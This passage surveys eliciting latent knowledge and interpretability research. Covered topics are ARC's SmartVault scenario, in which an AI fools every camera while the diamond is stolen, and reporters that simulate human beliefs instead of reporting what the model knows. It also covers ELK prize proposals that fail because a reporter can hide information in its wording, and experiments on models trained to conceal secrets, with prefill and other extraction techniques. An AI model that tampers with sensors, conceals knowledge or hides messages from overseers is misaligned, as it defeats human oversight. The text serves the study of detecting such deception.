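A full list of the states a model uses would include many that only track details such as brackets and commas. When a model answers a question about a patient, an overseer usually wants to know about the patient, including anything the model has worked out but left out of its answer. Under the latent-knowledge standard, interpretability should reveal this unstated knowledge. The overseer gets something she can question instead of a list of states, so the report only needs to answer the questions she asks.

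*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe. It sets out the problem using an imaginary security system.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that uses many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she doesn't know how to work the machines, so an AI system does it for her. The central part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video this second model rates highly.

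Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, so the system would choose that sequence as readily as one that kept the diamond safe. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even against a system that can fool every sensor. They also think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to guard against one's own security system.

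To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the picture in front of the camera, and in that sense it knows about the tampering. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was still there and get a truthful no, she would reject the plan without having to learn how the theft worked or anything else about the predictor's internal states.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

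The reporter is the component that answers her questions. In the simplest design, it reads the predictor's internal states, and people train it on questions whose answers they are sure of. They could get such questions by letting a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering would be obvious on the video. If the reporter answers these questions correctly, they would hope that it also correctly answers questions about plans nobody can follow.

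To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. The owner has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches these points for the diamond and reports its location in the owner's terms. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what the owner would believe after seeing them.

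A simplified version shows why training may not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let $d = 1$ if the diamond is in the room, and let $t = 1$ if someone has put an undetectable picture of it in front of the camera. The video shows a diamond when $v = \max(d, t) = 1$. The direct translator answers $d$, and the human simulator answers $v$.

| Diamond present ($d$) | Undetectable picture ($t$) | Video shows diamond ($v$) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
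|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

The weak AI can't produce an undetectable picture, so every training case has $t = 0$ and therefore $v = d$. Both reporters get every question right, so any loss that depends only on their answers is the same for both, however many training cases there are.

Adding harder cases can make the problem worse. Suppose the owner labels a case with $d = 0$ and $t = 1$. She believes the misleading picture and records "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes", and training penalises the direct translator for correctly answering "no". Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because they already distrust the method if the two score equally well on perfect data.

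A hospital could have the same problem if doctors train a reporter on patients whose notes make the diagnosis clear. On those patients, a reporter that predicts what a doctor would conclude from the notes will do as well as one that reports what the model knows, but it wouldn't help with a patient whose notes mislead the doctors. Later test results would provide better labels, but only for illnesses that the tests detect.

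### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for training methods that would favour the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32 for surviving the counterexamples it had already listed. ARC also described new ways the main families of proposals could fail.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters for variety, because the direct translator's answers vary even when the video stays the same. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Others proposed penalising a reporter if its workings helped someone predict human beliefs, as a human simulator's workings presumably would. But a simulator with scrambled workings would avoid the penalty. A popular proposal was to reward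 reporters whose answers helped a second AI, for instance in reconstructing the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

One prize-winning idea considers a series of cases in which a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although what happens in the vault is almost the same as in the previous case. Training could penalise such jumps. However, the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would then change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change what it describes, so the direct translator's answers would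 jump too.

ARC imagined these failures and did not observe them in trained networks. It wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, so it rejected a proposal if it could describe one coherent way the proposal might fail. A method that fails this test might still work on the models people build. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

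Interpretability researchers might hope to read the model's knowledge directly from its activations instead of training a reporter. If a single neuron represented the diamond's presence, they could look at that neuron, after ruling out that it represented a human's belief about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues expect the hard cases to be those in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations. Researchers would then need a way to choose among many candidate readings, such as checking whether readings of different parts of the network are consistent. If they could specify those checks in full, they could also use them to train a reporter, so interpretability and training face the same problem.

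The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later looked for something less demanding than a full translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor expects a safe-looking diamond in ordinary cases, then checking whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If the plan puts a picture in front of the camera, the predictor expects the same video for a different reason, which would be grounds for an alarm. ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The method would also succeed by definition if "the predictor knows the diamond is gone" just meant that the usual explanation fails, because no case could then count against it.

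### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The questions, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", must already mean something to the person who asks them, and the right answer must be unambiguous to someone who understands the situation. This rules out questions about concepts that humans lack.

Two examples show when a narrow reporter's answer counts as wrong. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. Even if tiny machines in his brain caused this, a narrow reporter may still attribute the answer to chance, because Alice had no explanation in mind that the machines would contradict. Then she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris. She assumes that he remembers it from school. If a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produced the answer, the reporter would be plainly wrong to confirm her assumption.

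Christiano and colleagues care most about how reassuring appearances came about. If a predicted video shows healthy, happy people, the owner needs to know whether the AI kept them safe or whether the camera is pointing at a film, lifelike machines, or actors told to look happy. She doesn't need to understand the technology behind the deception. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that such answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who are alive and free to learn can put off the harder questions about what they want.

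The restriction leaves out subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer devotes himself to making paperclips. He could not have noticed anything wrong at any point in those years, so no narrow question would have exposed the plan. A medical model that slowly shifted doctors' judgement through its choice of words could escape notice in the same way.

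Christiano and colleagues propose to deal with manipulation by other means, comparing the viewer's possible future selves. Beforehand, he would have been indifferent between many possible advertisements. If nearly all the future selves who saw the others would see little value in a life spent on paperclips, the one who values it is suspect. They point out that this comparison can also mislead. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, most possible future selves would favour madness. For an overseer, this means that a narrow reporter could be completely honest and still leave out something that would change her verdict.

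### Knowledge defined by use

Everything so far relies on an intuitive sense of what the predictor knows. In a later online discussion, Christiano summarized ARC's idea as saying that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X to get a lower loss, whether or not it can notice this dependence itself. He added that this "definitely isn't well-defined", and that this is the main way the whole problem is not well defined.

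The report gives a longer list of signs that a model which answered $A$ knew that $A'$ was better. The question should be about something in the world, $Z$, whose effects people roughly understand. The model should know how people talk about $Z$ well enough to answer correctly when people can judge the answer for themselves. Some feature of the model's computation should be reliably correlated with $Z$, and this correlation should cause the model's lower loss. Finally, on the particular input, the feature should help the model do better than it would if $A$ were the right answer.

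The causal part can be written roughly as follows. Let $f$ be the feature, $f'$ the value it would have if $Z$ were different, and $L$ the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(M(x;\, f \leftarrow f'))\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(x))\big].$$

The causal-use standard required only that changing the feature affect the output. This standard also requires that the change make the output worse by the measure used in training. It would probably rule out the supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B, since removing the carry hardly affected the model's addition.

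The latent-knowledge standard would also exclude some things that an overseer cares about. The sarcoidosis patients that OLMo invented, nearly all of them women, did not exist, so the internal state behind their gender was not knowledge of any fact about them. A hospital that asked only what the model knew about its patients could miss the bias. The standard is designed to catch a model that has a true picture of the world and conceals it, but many faults in a model don't involve concealed knowledge.

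Christiano and colleagues allow that a case could meet every condition on their list and still leave people thinking that the model didn't know, so they don't claim that the list defines knowledge. They leave the final decision to human judgement. They argue that the existing methods fail even in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows, so the borderline cases can wait. That is reasonable for someone trying to refute a method, but a regulator who has to certify a model will meet the borderline cases, and two competent regulators could disagree about them.

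### Ascription universality

By January 2019 Christiano had already tried to get round the lack of a definition. *Towards formalizing universality* describes a question-answering system $A$ that is better informed than some other computation $C$, whichever reasonable view one takes of what $C$ believes. He calls a system that can do this ascription universal. $A$'s own beliefs are easy to establish, because one asks it and takes its answers at face value. For $C$ there are several possibilities:

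- One can put questions to $C$ in some encoding and treat its outputs as answers, or look for the beliefs about hidden facts that would explain those outputs.
- One can suppose that $C$ is trying to achieve something. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes a line of play to be good for black.
- One can ask how $C$'s behaviour depends on the facts. A program that outputs 1 for 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, knows that it is prime. Christiano isn't sure that this can be made precise, since a prime number could not have been composite.
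- One can ascribe beliefs to a part of $C$, or to $C$ under certain conditions. A bilingual system that answers differently in Spanish and English can have two sets of beliefs.

Christiano accepts all of these and more, provided the ascription isn't doing the "hard work". If an observer tested numbers for primality herself and credited the results to a pocket calculator, the knowledge would be hers. A probe that compares two bits which the system never compares makes the same mistake. Christiano doesn't mind silly ascriptions, such as the claim that an addition program has opinions about what pleases God. Arbitrary opinions contain no useful information, so $A$ can easily do better.

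The next step is to define "better informed". It would be too much to ask that $A$ be more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will usually revise some of her estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore takes the viewpoint of a judge. One set of beliefs $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates another set $\mathbb{E}^2$, from the judge's viewpoint $\mathbb{E}$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

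for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is a set of expectations, which gives an estimate for every quantity. $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is $A$'s estimate of $X$, and $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ is the estimate that some ascription credits to $C$. $\Phi$ is a piece of information about the two sets of estimates, for example that $C$ puts $X$ below 0.1. "Nice" means roughly that $\Phi$ is simple to define and depends on finitely many estimates, without needing their exact values. The left side is what the judge expects $X$ to be once she has this information, and the right side is what she expects $A$'s estimate to be. If the two always agree, she trusts $A$ completely, and nothing she could learn about $C$'s estimates would make her overrule it.

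For the vault, let $X$ be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the judge thinks the two equally likely. She also thinks that $C$'s estimate always equals $X$, while $A$'s is always one half. When she learns that $C$'s estimate is below 0.1, she concludes that the diamond is gone. The left side is 0 and the right side is one half, so $A$ does not dominate $C$. If $A$ learns to extract what $C$ knows, its estimate also equals $X$, and both sides are 0. To dominate $C$, $A$ would have to pass the same test for every other quantity and every other piece of information.

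No fixed system could do this for all computations, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore lets $A$ grow with $C$, ideally so that $A$ is only slightly more powerful than $C$. For example, $A$ might be a debate, judged by a human, between two AIs that share $C$'s weights and activations.

Christiano has said that an overseer needs to learn which facts the model knows, and that she can do this without fully understanding what the model is doing. In his example of linear regression, someone who fits a line to data on age and blood pressure probably knows everything the resulting model knows, even though running the regression was much easier than choosing the coefficients by hand. If he is right, an overseer can ignore any part of a large model that adds no facts to what she has already learned. Identifying those parts is harder, because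 an image classifier that has learned to look for a particular curve in pictures of dogs may well know something its designers don't.

### Cheap truth

A reporter has to connect words such as "diamond" with states inside a network, as does anyone who ascribes beliefs to the network. Logicians call such a connection an interpretation. A sentence is true under an interpretation if it holds of whatever the interpretation assigns to its words. This model-theoretic kind of truth is easy to achieve, since by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. A large network has many states that an interpretation could assign to words. Even a reporter that never misstates what its interpretation implies may be using an interpretation that makes all the trainer's answers true, including the mistaken ones.

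Suppose the predictor has a different state for each of ten situations, and the owner has labelled six of them. A reporter that can use any function of the state can match the six labels and give either answer, yes or no, in each of the other four situations. That leaves $2^4 = 16$ interpretations that fit the labels equally well, and only one of them gives "diamond" its intended meaning in all ten situations. Causal abstraction has the same problem when alignment maps are unrestricted. More labels and a preference for simple interpretations would reduce the number of candidates, but the human simulator may be both simple and consistent with every label.

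One possible remedy is to train the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who look at the structure of the network as well as the answers. The experts could also follow a concept from when it first appears in training. But the reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, and the experts would already have to be able to interpret the network.

A system can also give harmful answers without containing any knowledge to interpret. For example, someone could store a deceptive AI's answers to every likely input in a table, then use the table in place of the AI. The answers would be just as deceptive, but the knowledge behind them was in the AI, and the table does no reasoning to which anyone could ascribe a hidden belief. Training a model to imitate a capable one could have a similar result, so an overseer may have to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

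### Translation costs and the judge's viewpoint

Even the intended interpretation is of little use if applying it takes too long. Going through points in space to find a diamond is easy, but in the worst cases that Christiano and colleagues consider, identifying the human concepts is more complex than the predictor itself. Christiano later expressed some hope of a limit. If knowledge is what the predictor uses to lower its loss, translation may never need more than

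$$K(\text{reporter}) \le K(\text{predictor}) + g(\text{human}),$$

where $K$ is complexity and $g$ depends only on how the human thinks about the world. The reporter could then become as complex as one likes in absolute terms while remaining, in his example, a thousandth as complex as the predictor.

Nobody has proved such a bound, and it wouldn't be enough to ensure that training produces the right reporter. Suppose we measure complexity by the number of operations, and the predictor needs $10^{12}$. A direct translator that needed a thousandth as many, $10^9$, would be feasible. But if a human simulator needed only $10^8$, a penalty on computation would still favour the simulator.

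In the dominance formula, $\mathbb{E}$ belongs to a particular judge, which creates a problem because $A$ has to know everything she knows. One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* pointed out that if she has just thought of a random number, $A$ fails unless it knows the number. Christiano gives a more realistic case, in which the engineers who built an AI are satisfied with it, judging by their own beliefs, but a user with different beliefs is not. The judge could evaluate $A$ without using some of her knowledge, but she would then need a reason to think this less informed viewpoint is good enough. Christiano suspects that this dependence on the judge comes from how he set up the definition and that a theory of justified belief would remove it, but he doesn't see an immediate way to get such a theory.

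Another commenter objected that the observer prescribes beliefs when she thinks she is discovering them. A bad chess move could come from a program that wants to win but has misjudged the position, or from one that sees the position clearly and wants to lose. Christiano responds to such worries by saying that he doesn't assume any fact of the matter about what a system believes, since $A$ has to outdo every reasonable ascription. That answer depends entirely on the word "reasonable", which he calls the biggest source of informality in the definition.

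### Experiments on hidden knowledge

In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) claim to have recovered knowledge that language models did not express, with an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent. Their tests covered three open models and used questions that invite common misconceptions, models trained to give wrong answers, and 400 scenarios about deception. For each question, they find sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differs between the correct answer and the wrong ones. They keep the features that make the correct answer more probable when amplified. Then they add those features to the model's state and check whether the model now answers correctly.

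The first two steps require the correct answer to the question being asked, so the owner can use the method only if she already knows whether the diamond is in the vault. Success also doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because pushing a model towards an answer can make it give that answer even if it had no idea the answer was correct.

Their definition of latent knowledge is an example of cheap truth. A model has latent knowledge, they propose, if its output is wrong but some linear function $\phi$ of its state scores the correct answer above the others. Take two candidate answers with states $h_1$ and $h_2$, and choose $\phi(h) = (h_1 - h_2)^\top h$. Then

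$$\phi(h_1) - \phi(h_2) = \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert^2,$$

which is positive whenever the states differ. Reversing the sign of $\phi$ favours the other answer. Unless the same $\phi$ has to work for many questions, the condition holds whichever answer is correct.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. The six accuracies that Park and colleagues list average 83.4 per cent. On average, they are 9.4 points higher than those of an earlier method that searches for consistent answers, not 6.2 as Park and colleagues claim, and 15.0 points higher than those of ordinary linear probes, not 9.1. An overseer has little reason to rely on these results.

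Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ran a more informative test. They trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it, so that they could compare every guess with the truth. They built three kinds:

- Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever saying it.
- User Gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, give advice that suits a woman or a man but deny knowing the user's gender.
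- A third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows the instruction, such as replying in Polish, and refuses to reveal it.

A smaller language model then served as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and got one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. Cywiński and colleagues measured how much each technique improved its guesses compared with giving it only a prompt and the reply.

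On ordinary prompts, information from the internal states helped the auditor in most settings. The auditor received either words that the logit lens found in a middle layer or descriptions of the most distinctive features from a sparse autoencoder. The same information from the models before their secret training didn't help, except in the Base64 case, where the original model could already decode some of the text. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of features, but they could also mislead, since one technique sometimes produced words for both genders from the User Gender models.

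Other prompts asked for the secret outright, and the best techniques for these used only text. In one, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, since it might have learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. Both succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the User Gender and Base64 models. Neither worked well on the Taboo models, although asking for the word in another language helped. White-box techniques, which use the model's internal states, beat the baseline for the User Gender and Base64 models but did much worse than the two text-based techniques.

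These experiments leave out the hardest part of the SmartVault problem. The model and the auditor already shared the concepts behind the secrets, which were a word, a gender and an instruction. The researchers also knew the right answers, so a human simulator could not have gone undetected by matching their labels. Cywiński and colleagues warn that each secret came from a single round of training, and that secrets which develop more naturally may be more spread out and harder to find.

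An earlier draft of their paper shows how easily such a test can overstate how well interpretability works. At first they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. The models developed activation patterns biased towards their secrets, and the white-box techniques did unrealistically well on the Taboo models. In the later version, ordinary conversations outnumbered training examples about the secret by at least ten to one, and nearly every technique failed against the Taboo models on direct questions.

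The white-box techniques also did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret. A Taboo model needs to retrieve the word "gold" to invent a hint, but not to refuse. On most refusals the activations may therefore contain little trace of the word, even though the model's parameters still allow it to give hints about the word a moment later. An overseer looking for such knowledge has to choose prompts that require the model to use it.

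## Beliefs, goals and other attitudes

If the SmartVault's AI has let a thief in, the owner needs to know whether the diamond is still there and whether the AI misjudged a lock or had the goal of getting rid of the diamond. A better lock helps only if the AI misjudged the old one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability should reveal a system's propositional attitudes, including its goals as well as its picture of the world.

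A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition. A person can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot, suppose that it is hot for the sake of argument, or give the proposition a credence of 0.5, meaning she thinks it is as likely to be true as false. Attitudes help explain action because agents tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want.

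Whether an AI can believe anything is controversial, since belief is usually thought to require a mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by allowing generalized attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70.

A list of active concepts isn't enough to tell which attitudes a model has. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one whose goal is for an earthquake to happen.

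### Three runs with "fire" active

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to help run its building, and the overseer finds the feature for "fire" active in three runs. In the first, several smoke detectors have gone off. In the second, one sensor shows a slight rise in temperature. In the third, a nurse has asked for a short story in which the east ward burns down.

| Run | Attitude to "There is a fire in the east ward" | Goal | Next action |
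|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Believes it (credence 0.95) | The patients get out | Calls the fire service |
| Warm sensor | Fears it (credence 0.05) | There is no fire | Sends someone to look |
| Story | Pretends it (credence near 0) | The nurse gets a good story | Writes the next scene |

Even a tool that decoded whole propositions could return the same sentence for all three runs. Amplifying the "fire" feature wouldn't distinguish them either, because it would probably make the model write more about fire in every run. The overseer would have to find the states that encode the model's credence and its goal. Lowering the credence in the first run should stop the call to the fire service, but the story could continue regardless of what the model believed about the real ward. The overseer most needs to recognise a model that wants to start a fire, and that model would have the same concept active.

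The fear in the second run looks like a combination of a low credence in a proposition and a strong desire that it be false. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how one could work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him, and he hoped to analyse every attitude in terms of those two. The pretence in the third run is harder to analyse this way, and Chalmers would let an interpreter add further attitudes where belief and desire are not enough.

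### A log of thoughts

Chalmers poses thought logging as a practical challenge. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system, including its weights and activations and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would link each attitude to the reasons for it and to the mechanism that produced it.

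Nobody could write a complete log of a model's attitudes, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. One remedy is to log only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, and omit dispositional ones, which a network stores in its weights until something activates them. But then a goal that the model will pursue only next month won't appear in the log until then. Alternatively, the logger could list only the most significant attitudes or search for those that meet some criterion, but either way somebody has to decide what matters.

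Chalmers compares four existing methods with this aim. Causal tracing comes close to finding single beliefs. Researchers use patching to find the layer that matters most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They can then edit that layer to make the model place the tower in Rome and advise a visitor to fly there. But the change is fragile, because the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time.

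Probes can also decode propositions. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, they recover which squares hold black or white pieces. When researchers alter the model's activations to change a square's decoded colour, its moves change to match. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names and countries, and another for which of them belong together, to recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. Researchers must already know which propositions are true to train such probes, and they have no comparable record of a model's goals.

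Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, which makes them better suited to an open-ended log, but they mostly yield concepts rather than propositions. Some of the features they find may not even be concepts. A feature for sycophancy is active when the model flatters someone, and a model can flatter without thinking about flattery. The last method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This already consists of propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities attached. Chalmers notes that it is often an inaccurate account of the model's internal processes and probably leaves out important attitudes. An overseer can't yet reliably find goals with any of the four methods.

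### Four conditions for a belief

Even for belief, researchers need to know what would count as one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Each of the imaginary models below meets all but one of the conditions.

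**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. A model would fail this condition if it had learned medicine, law and geography from forged textbooks that agree with one another. It could mark sentences as true or false consistently, use the same marks in every subject and rely on them when it answers, but most of what it marked as true would be false. One could reply that this model has beliefs, but mistaken ones. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that asking whether beliefs are reasonable given the evidence may be more appealing philosophically, but they choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why models succeed. They allow that reasonableness may be the better condition for models trained on specially prepared text.

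**Coherence** requires a model's credences to be consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to "Paris is in France", 0.7 to "Proust was a French author", and 0.95 to the two sentences joined by "and". All three sentences are true and all three credences are above one half, so the model is accurate. It may also be equally accurate in every subject and act on its credences. But two sentences can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, so it is unclear how confident the model is that Paris is in France.

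**Uniformity** requires one way of decoding to work across subjects. A model might mark true sentences about cities along one direction in its activations and true sentences about drugs along another, and still be accurate, coherent and guided by both. A hospital then couldn't use a probe trained on cities to learn what the model believes about drugs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical condition, since a model without it could still keep track of the truth. They cite weak evidence that real models are like this, from other researchers who found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities.

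**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to decide what to write, as an agent relies on its beliefs to decide what to do. A model could mark every sentence correctly, coherently and in the same direction without any later computation depending on the marks. To test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. The researcher then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, its answer may not depend on the representation.

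Relying on one condition alone has misled researchers. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true from false sentences, relying on accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because properties other than truth, such as being true in some imagined world, can be just as coherent.

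### An experiment on beliefs that guide answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal beliefs guide what models do. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with two competing answers. In the factual task, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. In the pronoun task, the model read a sentence such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen" and had to say what "it" meant. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

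To measure how strongly a candidate answer $b$ was present during this reasoning, the researchers took the hidden state $h_i^\ell$ at each step $i$ and layer $\ell$. They put it in place of the "x" in a second prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. The score $\psi$ was 1 if any of several continuations named the candidate and 0 otherwise. Belief dominance is the average of these scores over the whole reasoning $g$ and all $L$ layers:

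$$BD(g, b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L} \sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b).$$

In practice they used a band of middle and upper layers and only those steps at which at least one candidate appeared. They then subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. The median differences on the factual task were as follows:

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
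| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

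The false answer became more dominant when its source was more credible. Asserting the false answer increased its dominance much more than mentioning it did. Results on the pronoun task were similar but weaker. In both tasks, the model's final choice tended to be the more dominant candidate.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then tested for a causal effect. They took a hidden state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it at intervals during the reasoning. The gap between the model's scores for the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer they were promoting. Chance would give 50 per cent. Even a small shift in the intended direction counted as a success, whether or not the model switched answers.

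A final experiment tested whether the models could monitor these states. The models saw 30 examples labelled low, middle or high by dominance, with no explanation of the labels, and then had to label new cases. Their accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, compared with 0.33 for guessing, and Llama did not do significantly better than chance on the pronoun task.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a state of this kind influences the answer, which is part of the use condition, but weaker evidence that the state is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as the representation of a concept that arises in response to an input, so a belief about the capital of France is a representation of Paris or New York. As the fire example showed, a model can represent something without believing it. It may represent New York because it takes New York to be the capital, because it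 is arguing against that claim, or because it is playing along. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions, but doesn't distinguish a model that has changed its view from one that has agreed to defer to the user.

### Starting from behaviour

A person can act on a claim without believing it. A doctor may treat a patient as allergic to penicillin even though she doubts that the patient is. Philosophers call this acceptance. Belief should change only with the evidence, but acceptance also depends on what is at stake, so the doctor might drop the assumption if the only other drug were dangerous. Gemma tilted most strongly towards the false answer when the prompt included an instruction to treat the user as authoritative, which looks more like acceptance than belief.

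Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. An acceptance can influence the output, occur across many topics and be fairly coherent, so it may pass the tests for belief. They also give reasons to think that mappings from internal states to attitudes are fragile. Probes on the Othello model give very different results depending on whether researchers label squares by colour or relative to the player whose turn it is. A supposed truth direction might instead track what experts widely believe, because the two nearly always coincide in the training data.

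Intentions are similarly hard to identify from internal evidence. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined a model that plans the last word of a rhyming couplet in advance, and found that a rhyme it had not chosen still influenced the line. He took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan also keep a backup plan in mind, and that it influences what they do. The same internal evidence fits both readings, and Friedman and Duede think only behaviour in a wider range of situations could decide between them.

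Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour and to vary the training, prompts, available tools and conversation so far. A good test is severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail it if it lacked the capability in question. As an example, they describe a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then watched whether they picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models read about the subject or debated it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. An overseer can use this result without deciding whether the models believed anything. Friedman and Duede still see some value in internal methods, but as the smaller part of the work.

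One argument for internal methods is that behavioural evidence is limited. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that economists can pay people for accurate forecasts to learn what they think, but nobody can pay a language model. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's internal states exactly. Part of their argument is weaker now than in 2024, when they could still say that language models don't plan far ahead. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study. A more lasting problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. They also acknowledge that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, which matters because an overseer has to make decisions about contexts that nobody has tested.

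The defender can also adapt the behavioural test for acceptance. A researcher could vary the evidence and the stakes separately while reading the state that supposedly marks a sentence as true. If the state changes with the evidence but not when only the stakes change, it behaves like a belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself. They are right about the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the test is impossible.

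In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world. These states carry information, affect behaviour, support reasoning, share some of the structure of what they represent, and result from a selective process in training. But Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief and desire also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. If they are right, an overseer who attributes a belief or goal to a model based on its activations also needs evidence that the model has such dispositions.

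### The same attitude in different networks

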